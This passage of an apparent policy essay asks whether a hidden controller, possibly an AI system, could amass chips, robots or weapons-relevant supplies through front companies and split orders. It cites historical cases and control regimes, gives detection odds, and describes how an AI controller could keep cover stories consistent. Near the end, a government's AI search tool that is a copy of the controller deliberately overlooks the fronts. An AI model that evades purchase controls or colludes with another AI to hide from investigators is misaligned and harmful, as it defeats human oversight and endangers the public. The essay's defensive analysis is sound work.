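Libya's order shows how far such a network could divide the work. It called for about 10,000 centrifuges with roughly 100 different components each, or a million parts in all, according to a report quoted by Dawn. Workshops in several countries made the parts and sent them to Dubai for shipment to Libya. One was Scomi Precision Engineering's factory outside Kuala Lumpur. Taipei Times (2004) reported that workers there said they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. A Malaysian police report reproduced by Iran Watch says the factory's components could not form a complete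 centrifuge on their own. The police cleared the manufacturer but concluded that the middleman knew what the parts were for, according to Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*.

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003, Italian authorities stopped the ship BBC China and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 arranged the seizure and apparently had an informant inside the network. David Albright, who has studied Iraq's purchases and Khan's, thinks the network was detected because it "overreached", according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. Both accounts may be true, since a bigger order needs more people and any of them may talk.

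Libya gave up its programme that December without a working enrichment plant. Almost a year after the seizure, police raided a factory outside Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel processing system for the Libyan plant, packed into 11 freight containers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, nobody had detected this branch before. In the splitting model's terms, the links between suppliers were weak, so one discovery exposed only part of the network. This protected the Johannesburg factory for a while, but it didn't help Libya because the plant needed all the parts.

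### Unwitting suppliers and open companies

The Malaysian factory is good evidence for the view that a hidden controller could build up industry anyway. Contract manufacturers make parts to a customer's drawings, and they have little reason to ask what the finished product will do. A controller could order robot joints from one company, frames from another and circuit boards from a third. An AI system might also keep track of a million parts from dozens of workshops much more easily than Khan's associates did.

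Robot parts should attract less suspicion than centrifuge parts, because a robot's elbow joint is the same whether the robot will stack shelves or guard a headquarters. In Iraq, by contrast, UN inspectors found machines with special fittings that left little doubt about their intended use.

Contract manufacturers can make parts, but someone still has to put them together, test them and fix what doesn't work, which is where Iraq and Libya got stuck. For a large production line, that takes a large building and people who know what the line makes. Automation could reduce the number of people, but a controller would need capable robots before it could rely on them to build more. Contract manufacturing also doesn't help with goods that have only one source, such as EUV machines, which no workshop can make from a drawing.

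An ordinary robotics company can build far more, because it doesn't need to hide. It can order actuators by the million, build a large plant, recruit engineers and advertise its growth to investors. AgiBot shipped almost twice as many robots in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, and Unitree has listed its shares in Shanghai. A controller who owned such a company or directed its managers would have to hide only that fact. Iraq had little more to hide when it held a stake in H&H Metalform. Its representative attended one shareholders' meeting a year and never tried to influence how the firm was run.

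The company would normally hand its robots over to customers, but the robots might remain within the controller's reach. The company would still own any robots it rented out, and companies in China already rent out humanoids. It might also keep some control over robots it sold if it updated their software remotely. In either case, tens of thousands of robots could be at work in other people's buildings without front companies or unexplained purchases.

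A company that grows openly, however, can't hide how many robots it makes. Market researchers publish exact figures for AgiBot's yearly shipments, and competitors, staff and safety inspectors can see what a factory makes. A company that ships 5,000 robots a year may never have to explain who really controls it, but one that ships a million would be 20 times the size of the whole 2026 market. Governments would probably want to know who could give orders to those robots, even if every sale was legal.

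## Do controls on weapons-relevant supplies catch split orders?

A million robots would be hard to overlook, but some weapons need very little material. A home-made bomb or a pathogen might use too small a share of the world's supplies to show up in a material balance. Governments therefore control individual sales. Someone has to check each buyer, and in some cases someone also adds up what that buyer has bought elsewhere.

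| Control | Who checks the buyer | Are purchases added up across sellers? | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives precursors (EU) | The seller, plus a national authority for private buyers who need a licence | No, though suspicious sales go to a national contact point | The seller's suspicion |
| Chemicals used to make illegal drugs (US) | The seller | Usually not, but most states link pharmacies' sales of some medicines | An unusual order |
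| Radioactive sources (US) | A regulator licenses the buyer, and the seller checks the licence | Only for the two most dangerous categories | Every transfer in those two categories |
| Synthetic DNA (US, federally funded buyers) | The seller, using approved screening software | No, though flagged orders go to federal authorities | A dangerous sequence or a doubtful customer |

### Explosives precursors

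An explosives precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also turn into an explosive. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the public from buying the most dangerous ones without a licence, and some countries issue no licences. According to a European Parliament summary, authorities that issue licences must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Businesses don't need a licence, but sellers must ask them about their trade and how they plan to use the chemical.

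The regulation requires sellers and online marketplaces to report a transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, but it sets no running total that triggers a report. The European Parliament says each country must have a contact point that takes these reports day and night. An official there could connect two suspicious purchases from different shops, but would never hear about purchases that seemed normal to each seller. Someone who splits an order evenly among ten shops gives ten sellers a chance to become suspicious, but each sees only a tenth of the total.

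Under the previous EU rules, some countries only registered sales, which didn't deter criminals. Companies could also buy precursors they had no professional need for. Sellers now question business customers to prevent this, but the check still depends on one seller's judgement of one customer.

### Chemicals with cumulative limits

Some chemical controls do add up purchases. US rules on chemicals that can be turned into illegal drugs make a seller count everything a customer buys in a calendar month. Once the total passes a threshold, the seller has to verify the customer's identity and keep a record, and must report unusual orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. This catches a customer who returns to the same seller every few days, but not one who goes to a different seller each time, because the sellers don't combine their totals.

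The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also uses cumulative totals. Governments declare plants that make or use more than a set amount of certain chemicals in a year, and international inspectors can visit those plants. Governments also declare national imports and exports of these chemicals, which the inspectors' organisation can compare, much as Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers. The trade declarations often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different reporting rules, so a small diversion would be hard to detect.

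The best evidence on adding up purchases across sellers comes from pharmacies. US law limits how much of certain cold medicines a person can buy in a day and in 30 days, because one of the ingredients can be used to make an illegal drug. Pharmacies originally kept separate logbooks. Most states now link these records electronically, so a pharmacist sees at once if a sale would take the customer over the limit.

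In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that these systems helped enforce the limits and gave police useful leads, but hadn't reduced the number of illegal drug laboratories. Drug makers got around the limits by having many people buy for them. In two states that required a prescription instead, the number of laboratories found fell. Linked records stop one person from buying too much under one name, but they don't show that 50 people are buying for the same laboratory, and they wouldn't show that 400 fronts were buying for the same controller.

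### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and inspect welds. A terrorist could combine one with explosives in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. Regulators rank sources in five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers of radioactive sources, though 40 states have taken over most of this work. For category 1 and 2 sources, sellers must check the buyer's licence with the regulator or through a central system, and a national database records each transfer by the end of the next business day. For category 3 sources, sellers must establish that the buyer has a licence but don't have to check with the regulator, and the database doesn't cover the sale. Several category 3 sources can add up to a category 2 quantity. The category 2 threshold therefore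 works like the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, except that no rule requires anyone to add related purchases together.

GAO has tested these controls covertly several times. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes one test of whether regulators would license companies that didn't exist. Investigators invented three companies, leased an empty space for each, and applied for licences to hold a category 3 radioactive source. They did not try to make the spaces look like working businesses. After visiting, officials refused two of the licences but granted the third, accepting the investigators' assurances. GAO then got sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 sources that together reached category 2.

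Three applications are too few to give a reliable refusal rate, but they show how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose two thirds of false applicants fail. If every refusal led to an investigation that exposed the other fronts, a controller with five fronts would have only about a 0.4% chance of getting all five through. If a refused applicant could simply walk away, each front would be another attempt, and a controller who needed only one licence would have an 87% chance of getting it.

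The NRC responded by training licensing officials, and in 2019 it updated the guidance for the visits they must make to unknown applicants. GAO considers its recommendation on those visits fulfilled. The NRC didn't adopt two other recommendations, which would have put category 3 sources in the national database and made sellers check category 3 licences with a regulator.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that in the next test, investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy category 3 sources from two American sellers. They paid the invoices, then refused delivery so that the material was returned safely. The purchases showed that a buyer might reach a category 2 quantity by using more than one seller. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO also tried to order a third source but failed because the forgery was noticed.

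The NRC agreed that the weakness needed prompt attention, and its staff drafted a rule requiring sellers to verify category 3 licences. In March 2024 the commissioners split 2–2 on whether to propose it, which ended the attempt. According to GAO's status notes, the NRC had taken no further action on the requirement by March 2026. The NRC is also behind schedule on licences that are harder to forge, which it expects to finish in early 2027.

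Cost was one reason for leaving things as they were. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) puts the most expensive option for tracking category 3 sources and licences at about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run. NRC staff had concluded in 2017 that the risk didn't justify the expense. They mainly counted deaths and injuries from radiation, which experts consulted by GAO think are unlikely even with a large source. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost business. It cites estimates by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that a dirty bomb with a category 1 or category 3 quantity would cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage.

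Tracking would cost about $28 million over ten years. On Sandia's lower figure, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack in that time by about 0.12 percentage points, or 1 in 860. The NRC could still be right if the real chance is smaller, or if tracking wouldn't stop the attacker. But smaller sources don't always do less damage. An accidental leak at a Seattle hospital in 2019 involved only a category 4 quantity and cost $156 million.

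In April 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing security for category 1 and 2 material. The proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), would, among other changes, end the weekly check that category 2 material is still in place. The NRC argues that people use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss anyway. None of the changes would affect the tracking of sales. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the final rule's date.

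A buyer who got past all these controls could do very expensive damage to a city centre, but would be hardly any closer to decisive power. Biological weapons are the category in which a small purchase might bring a buyer much closer to it.

### Synthetic DNA

Researchers order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens, so many companies screen the order and the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that sellers should verify every customer's identity and, when an order contains a sequence of concern, check that the customer and purpose are legitimate. Governments are responsible for investigating suspicious customers. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, most countries rely mainly on export controls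 for enforcement, which penalise a seller only for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence.

American screening of nucleic acid orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies (2026)* traces how it became a condition of federal research funding, and how a 2025 executive order left it in doubt. The framework published in 2024 would have dealt directly with split orders. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, sellers would have had to look, from October 2026, for short sequences that could be assembled into a dangerous one, even if the customer had ordered them at different times. This requirement covered orders from the same customer to the same seller.

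The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and run orders through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. The companies that run this software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised.

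A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, but the rules don't apply to privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants legislators to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

Biologists interviewed about the policy mostly welcomed it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make misuse harder but warned that a buyer could still split an order among several suppliers (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal Science). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories, and that someone can modify a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

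In Senate testimony, Esvelt (2024) described an FBI-approved experiment to test whether the United States could control access to pandemic viruses. His team ordered DNA fragments of one such virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped. No company could know that others were supplying the rest. Together, the fragments were enough to make the virus three times over.

The experiment is strong evidence that sellers acting separately could miss a split order in 2024. It doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed, because an attacker would also need the skill to turn DNA into a working virus. Esvelt thinks thousands of people have that skill. The experiment also took place before the new reporting rules. Two companies did not ship, but the other 36 could learn of a refusal like that only if someone told them.

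Split orders are harder to hide with DNA than with chips, because a fragment of DNA can reveal what it came from, while an order for 250 chips looks the same whether the buyer wants 250 or 100,000 in total. If software recognises the fragments, nobody needs to link the separate orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs on dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned and the researchers had then cut into pieces. Two of the programs reliably recognised even very short pieces, and the other two improved after upgrades. These results cover only the software, and a seller still has to use it and act on what it finds.

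How many sellers do so matters a great deal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity fund Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of sellers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous fragment, a seller picked at random has a 72% chance of catching it. One order escapes 28% of the time, but five orders to five sellers all escape only about 0.2% of the time. Splitting makes discovery more likely here, as it does in the earlier model when each front carries a fixed risk.

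The calculation fails if the buyer knows which sellers don't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to keep buyers unsure of this. The calculation also assumes that one caught order leads to an investigation, so the reports to the FBI may be as important as the screening.

### The price of pooling records

In all four systems, a control that checks one sale at a time can miss split purchases. Pooling records across sellers would catch more of them, but the drawbacks differ from one good to another.

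Privacy is the main obstacle to catching split orders of explosives precursors. While negotiating the EU regulation, the Council of the EU added wording so that online marketplaces would not be required to monitor all their users, a requirement that EU law prohibits. Marketplaces need only "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate procedures" for detecting suspicious sales. The pharmacy systems go further and record every purchase of the medicines they cover, although nearly all the buyers are people with colds.

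DNA companies worry more about their business. A sequence can be a customer's most valuable secret, and a company that delays orders to check them may lose customers to one that doesn't. NTI notes that responsible firms already compete with firms that skip the safeguards. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a "safe harbor", or legal protection for companies that share information about security risks. Approved screening software could also help, because a single program may check orders for many sellers. The program could in principle compare orders across sellers without showing one seller another's orders, using cryptography like that proposed for comparing cloud companies' customers.

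The prescription rule and the NRC's visits are more promising than pooled records against a buyer who uses many names, because each buyer has to prove a need or show a real workplace. In the splitting model, such checks raise the fixed risk of every front. They also delay every honest buyer, and governments accept that delay more readily for radioactive sources than they would for ordinary laboratory supplies.

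Financial regulation makes the most use of fixed thresholds, and it specifically criminalizes splitting transactions to stay under them. Nuclear suppliers rely more on judging what an order is for. Neither approach would work for goods that millions of people buy for harmless reasons.

### Drones

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with small drones that it had secretly brought close to them on ordinary trucks. One base was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those were destroyed.

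The drones were simple quadcopters, similar to those that hobbyists fly. Even at $2,000 each, 117 of them would cost only $234,000. Investigators could not have used a register of drone sales to pick out so few among the millions sold, or to tell which ones would carry explosives. Russia was at war and had good reason to look for an attack, but its security services didn't find this one in time. The case is good evidence that a group can covertly assemble consumer goods and use them to destroy equipment worth thousands of times as much.

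It is weaker evidence about what a private controller could do. The attackers had a state's backing, including military explosives, intelligence about the targets and trained drone pilots. They also chose targets suited to small weapons, since the bombers were parked in the open and Russia no longer makes most of the types they hit.

The attack reduced Russia's bomber force but gave Ukraine no control over the bases or the territory around them. It left Russia's nuclear missiles and submarines untouched. Within a week, Russia launched one of its largest drone and missile attacks of the war to that point. It also moved some of its surviving bombers to more distant bases, where a similar attack would be harder.

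## Would anyone connect the records in time to act?

The 400 front companies would leave records at every step, from the invoice for the chips to the electricity bill. Each record would go to an organisation that collects it for its own purposes, and most of those organisations would deal with only a few of the fronts.

| Holder | What it sees | What keeps its records apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and dealers | Their own customers, quantities and delivery addresses | Commercial secrecy, and competition law, which discourages rivals from sharing customer lists |
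| Customs offices | Declared goods, values and importers, but no domestic sales | Each country has its own files, and US importers can keep their names out of public shipping records |
| Power utilities | How much electricity an address uses and who pays for it | Customer privacy rules, and about 3,000 separate utilities in the United States alone |
| Planning offices | Building work and large generators | The files are often public but scattered over thousands of towns and counties |
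| Banks | Payments, and the owners a company has named | Bank secrecy, though US banks may tell one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism |
| Tax authorities | Income, payroll and the cost of equipment | Tax secrecy, with a limited list of exceptions |

A tax authority may be best placed to notice, since a front company that writes off $7.5 million of servers has to declare them. But that is normal for a cloud company, and it isn't the tax authority's job to add up the servers declared by many such companies.

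Public records can be just as hard to combine. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gives the example of xAI's second data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose gas turbines are across the state border in Mississippi. Someone who read only the Tennessee permits would have missed them.

### The Soviet grain purchase of 1972

In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union bought an enormous amount of American wheat without using any front companies. At the end of June a team from Exportkhleb, the Soviet state grain trader, began calling American grain companies from a Washington hotel. According to Fialka, who reconstructed the deal for the Washington Star that October, the team talked to Cargill, one of those companies, about corn and barley and changed the subject when its chief trader mentioned wheat.

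Six companies then sold Exportkhleb 428 million bushels of wheat for about $700 million, according to GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*. The largest seller, Continental Grain, supplied 197 million bushels and the smallest 20 million. *The Russian Wheat Deal Hindsight vs. Foresight* (Luttrell, 1973) put the purchase at 30% of average annual US production. The sellers apparently didn't expect the purchase either. The day before the first sale, the five companies that showed GAO their records had together promised slightly more wheat than they had bought, so they had to buy wheat for the Soviet orders as prices rose.

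The US government had several clues. CIA's *Washington Star Articles, 'Big Soviet Wheat Deal,' Parts 1 and 2*, a memo correcting Fialka's account, cites an unclassified report of 26 June that a third of the Soviet winter grain was lost and that more wheat purchases might follow. According to Evans, in *Agriculture Sales and the Making of Détente*, Soviet negotiators had also accepted American credit terms they had rejected in April. The two governments signed the credit agreement on 8 July, in which the Soviets promised to buy at least $200 million of grain in the first year. World Perspectives' *Catching Up on Exports Sales* notes that officials knew Exportkhleb was meeting the exporters, who treated the details of their sales as confidential.

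The Department of Agriculture had the most useful figures. Large traders sent its Commodity Exchange Authority, which policed futures trading, a weekly statement of the grain they owned and the grain they had promised to sell. The officials who ran the department's wheat export subsidy didn't receive these statements. An assistant secretary told GAO that he had only recently discovered them, and he began to get them in about July 1973, a year after the sales. GAO thought that proper use of the statements would have alerted the department sooner. But it acknowledged that the statements mixed domestic and foreign business, and that a weekly report might come too late in such a fast-moving deal.

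The news broke in August because someone told the press. Fialka reports that a man calling himself John Smith, who claimed to belong to British intelligence, repeatedly called a trade publication. Sosland, publisher of Milling & Baking News, says the magazine broke the story.

By then it was too late to protect the price. The department had been subsidising exports to keep wheat cheap for foreign buyers, and it spent $316 million on this in a year for which it had budgeted $67 million. By August 1973 wheat cost almost three times as much as a year earlier, though Luttrell attributes part of the rise to poor harvests elsewhere and other shortages. But the exporters had shipped very little of the grain by the end of September 1972, so the government could still have kept it in the country by breaking contracts it had subsidised.

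Luttrell attributes the lack of alarm to the surplus grain the United States had struggled with for decades. The country was paying farmers to leave about 50 million acres a year unplanted, so a huge order looked like good news, even to people with money at stake. In mid-August, traders were selling wheat for delivery the following May at $1.85 a bushel, and when May came, wheat cost $2.71.

### The rule that followed, and how the Soviets got round it

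Congress responded in 1973 by requiring exporters to report their sales. Under the current rules, according to a USDA fact sheet, an exporter must report by the next afternoon if it sells at least 100,000 tons of certain commodities to one destination in a day, or 200,000 tons in a week. The 1972 purchase was about 11.7 million tonnes of wheat, more than 100 times the daily threshold. USDA keeps each company's figures confidential, publishes the totals and checks its data against the Census Bureau's. Governments rarely add up sales across competing sellers like this, and doing so would probably have revealed the 1972 purchase within days.

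A separate 1975 agreement required Moscow to tell Washington if it bought more than 8 million tons of American grain in a year. Time's *Another Soviet Grain Sting* describes how Soviet agents avoided this requirement in 1977 by ordering through European companies and the European subsidiaries of American dealers, whose purchases didn't count toward the total. Front companies in Paris chartered the ships. At sea, someone changed the cargo papers, which had said "Destination Rotterdam", to show that the grain would go on to the Soviet Union.

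The Soviets secretly signed contracts for 18 to 20 million tons of grain from four countries. The CIA and the Department of Agriculture had expected a good Soviet harvest. They learned otherwise when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced the real figure, more than three months after the buying began. Time lists signs that might have warned them. Freight rates had risen by 15%, grain prices had crept up at harvest time, when they usually fall, and traders in Chicago had been hearing for eight weeks about large Soviet purchases.

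The controller's 400 fronts resemble the 1977 purchase more than the 1972 one. A rule that adds up sales by declared buyer or destination works only if the declarations are true. The fronts' purchases would also leave fewer market signals, because 100,000 chips are probably too small a share of sales to move prices noticeably.

### Flannery Associates

In Solano County, California, officials could see the purchases but couldn't tell who was behind them. Starting in 2018, a company called Flannery Associates bought more than 50,000 acres of farmland there for $800 million to $900 million. ABC7 News counted over 300 parcels, dozens of them bordering Travis Air Force Base on three sides. The county's administrator said Flannery paid many times what the land was worth and that officials were getting concerned as early as 2019.

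Flannery's founder had formed it in Delaware, where the law protects the identity of a company's owners. Members of Congress feared a threat to national security and asked for federal investigations. By July 2023 the Air Force had been investigating for about eight months, and Representative John Garamendi told KQED that nobody could work out where the money came from or what it was for.

The company itself revealed the plan in August 2023, when it sent residents a poll about building a new city. The mayor of nearby Fairfield learned of it from the poll, according to The Real Deal's *Who is Flannery?* (2023). On 25 August the New York Times named the investors, a group of Silicon Valley billionaires. Another congressman, Mike Thompson, told ABC7 News that the company had considered secrecy essential until it owned enough land. The public learned who the buyer was about five years after the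 first purchases, when the buyer no longer needed secrecy.

Some landowners had worked out part of what was happening earlier. Courthouse News describes text messages in which they discussed agreeing on a price so that Flannery's lawyers couldn't play them off against each other. Flannery sued for $510 million, alleging collusion, and had settled with the last of them by January 2026, according to Law360's *Flannery Assoc. LLC v. Barnes Family Ranch Assoc., LLC et al*. But the landowners were neighbours dealing with one named company. A dealer in Frankfurt who sells servers to one front company has no reason to share information with a dealer in Singapore who sells to another.

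Exposure came too late to stop the purchases, but opponents could still obstruct the city because nobody can build one without public permission. The land was zoned for farming, and in 2024 the company withdrew a ballot measure to change that. *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push* (Wolffe and Yu, 2026) reports that the company was still lobbying state leaders in June 2026 for a faster environmental review. *Early results show Hernandez likely to keep Suisun mayoral seat* (Jones, 2026) reports that the project was also an issue in November's mayoral election in Suisun City, which might absorb the land. The controller's fronts, by contrast, could use existing buildings and would need far less permission.

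### How a boom hides a buyer

Rapid growth can make a purchase look normal, just as a surplus made the 1972 purchase look welcome. Suppose analysts can predict yearly chip sales to within about 5%. In a market of one million chips, their typical error is 50,000, so an unexplained purchase of 100,000 would be worth investigating. In a market of ten million, the typical error is 500,000, and the same purchase would be too small to stand out. Predictions also tend to get worse during a boom. The humanoid robot market has grown so quickly that an order for 4,000 is far less noticeable in 2026 than in 2025.

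Odd-looking buildings also stop standing out. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio is partly housed in weatherproof tents, and Epoch AI estimates that it uses 691 megawatts. Epoch AI's method of estimating cooling capacity from the fans can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, according to 404 Media. An analyst relying only on the fans couldn't tell whether a site that size had room for another 100,000 H100s.

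Shortages work against the hidden buyer. When supply is short, customers ask who is ahead of them in the queue, and sellers have enough other buyers to turn away anyone who seems doubtful. One result is that Nvidia demands cloud companies' customer lists before it allocates chips. A controller would do best in a market that is growing fast but has stock to spare.

### People who talk

An anonymous caller, a head of state and one buyer's own opinion poll exposed the three buyers, rather than an analyst combining records. Similarly, a defector and informants helped expose Iraq's nuclear programme and Khan's network. These cases are a reason to expect concealment to fail even if nobody pools the data.

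Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A controller that needs few human accomplices would be harder to expose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 people know who controls the 400 fronts and each has a 1% chance per year of telling someone. The chance that at least one talks is 18% in a year and 63% in five years. If an AI system runs the companies and only two people know, the five-year chance falls to about 10%.

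Most of the fronts' staff would have nothing to reveal, because a technician who maintains 250 chips for a small cloud company would not see that it belongs to a larger operation. Some might find it strange that the owner never visits, or that their studio has no films to work on. Rewards could encourage people to report such suspicions, as they did in Iran, but could also bring in many tips about businesses that are just badly run.

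Neighbours, journalists and rival bidders usually look into a purchase because it affects them. Flannery overpaid, surrounded an air base and pressed farmers to sell. A front company that buys 250 chips at the market price and keeps its cooling fans quiet gives them no such reason to look.

### Pooling the records

The broadest proposals would combine company registrations, customs data, building permits, grid requests, job advertisements, satellite images and water use. An analyst might then see that a three-month-old company had imported servers, rented a unit with a large power connection and advertised for a technician. Some of this data would be nearly useless for detecting a small front, which might hire two people and, if air-cooled, use hardly any water. The most valuable records would show links between fronts, such as a shared address, lawyer or supplier.

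Any such system would also flag innocent companies. In a hypothetical example, the database covers a million companies that own servers, and 400 of them are fronts. A first check flags 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent companies. A second check examines only the companies the first one flagged, and it flags 90% of the fronts among them.

| Stage | Fronts flagged | Innocent companies flagged | Share that are fronts |
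|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 400 (unflagged) | 999,600 (unflagged) | 0.04% |
| After the first check | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| After a second check whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 324 | 100 | 76% |
| After a second check that repeats 30% of the first's errors | 324 | 2,999 | 10% |

After one check, about 28 of every 29 flagged companies are innocent. The third row shows how much pooling data can help if the second source wrongly flags different companies. The fourth row is more realistic, because a young company with a foreign owner and a high electricity bill may look suspicious in every file for the same harmless reason.

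Finding one front might be enough for investigators to start tracing the others, so they wouldn't have to visit all 10,356 companies that fail the first check. If they picked 100 at random, they would have a 97% chance of including at least one front. At 40 hours per company, that would take two people a year. If they could recognise only one in 20 of the fronts they visited, they would need about 1,700 visits for a 95% chance of identifying one. That would take 34 people a year, which a government could easily afford.

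The checks may be harder to keep going when there is no hidden controller to find. The first check would still flag 10,000 companies a year. If the chance that a scheme exists in a given year is 1%, a flagged company has roughly one chance in 2,900 of being part of it. Inspectors might go for decades without finding a scheme, and become careless or lose their budget. Catching smugglers and tax evaders in the meantime could justify some of the cost.

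A pooled database would also be dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. A controller who gained access to the database could see which fronts had attracted suspicion and close them. The grain reporting system is more modest: one office sees the confidential figures, and everyone else sees only totals. A similar system for chips would show how many chips small companies were buying in each country, but it wouldn't identify the fronts.

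### Does AI help the searcher or the hider?

AI systems could compare millions of invoices, permits and job advertisements in many languages, and notice that 40 unrelated companies had described themselves in nearly the same words. This would make pooled records much more useful. It wouldn't help with files that the law keeps closed, and it wouldn't have helped in 1972, when one office didn't send a weekly report to another in the same department.

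A controller could use AI to write 400 different cover stories, keep 400 sets of accounts consistent and vary the dates of the orders. Investigators who found one front would then be less likely to find the others. The controller could also run its paperwork through detection software before submitting it. But better paperwork would not reduce the electricity that the chips need.

There is little direct evidence about which side gains more. The nearest test is the DNA screening experiment with AI-redesigned proteins, where the defenders could fix their software because friendly researchers told them what it had missed. A real controller would not do that.

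If the hidden controller is an AI system, the AI that a government uses to search the records might be a copy of it and overlook the front companies on purpose. The government could test for this by planting fake front companies in the data, much as GAO's investigators used invented companies to test the controls on radioactive material.

### Accumulation against response

The delays in these cases range from about a month for the 1972 grain purchase to four years between the first official concern about Flannery and the naming of its investors. A delay matters more the faster the controller's equipment grows. If the equipment doubles every year, roughly Binder's rate for an automated economy, it grows by 6% in a month and 16-fold in four years. It would grow fourfold in two years, which is about the time between the start of the American investigation of Megaspeed and the company's blacklisting.

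Faster growth soon becomes hard to hide. A controller who starts with 100,000 chips and doubles the number every three months would have 25.6 million after two years, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Its orders would cause shortages and drive up prices long before then. A buyer can therefore grow quickly and stay hidden only while it is small, or in a market that is growing almost as fast.

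An AI controller could rent computing much faster than any of these investigations moved, but it could lose the accounts just as quickly. Chips that the fronts buy take longer to arrive, but seizing them could require court orders in a dozen countries. Sellers can often act before governments do. Nvidia, for example, stopped supplying Megaspeed about 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted it.

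Investigators have the most time when the controller needs heavy industry. GE Vernova's queue for gas turbines is now so long that a controller who joined a queue of that length when Flannery made its first purchase might still have been waiting when newspapers named Flannery's investors. A controller who needs only to run a finished AI system on 100,000 chips has no such wait and can stop buying once the last delivery arrives. Investigators who started late would then be looking for 400 companies that no longer place orders.
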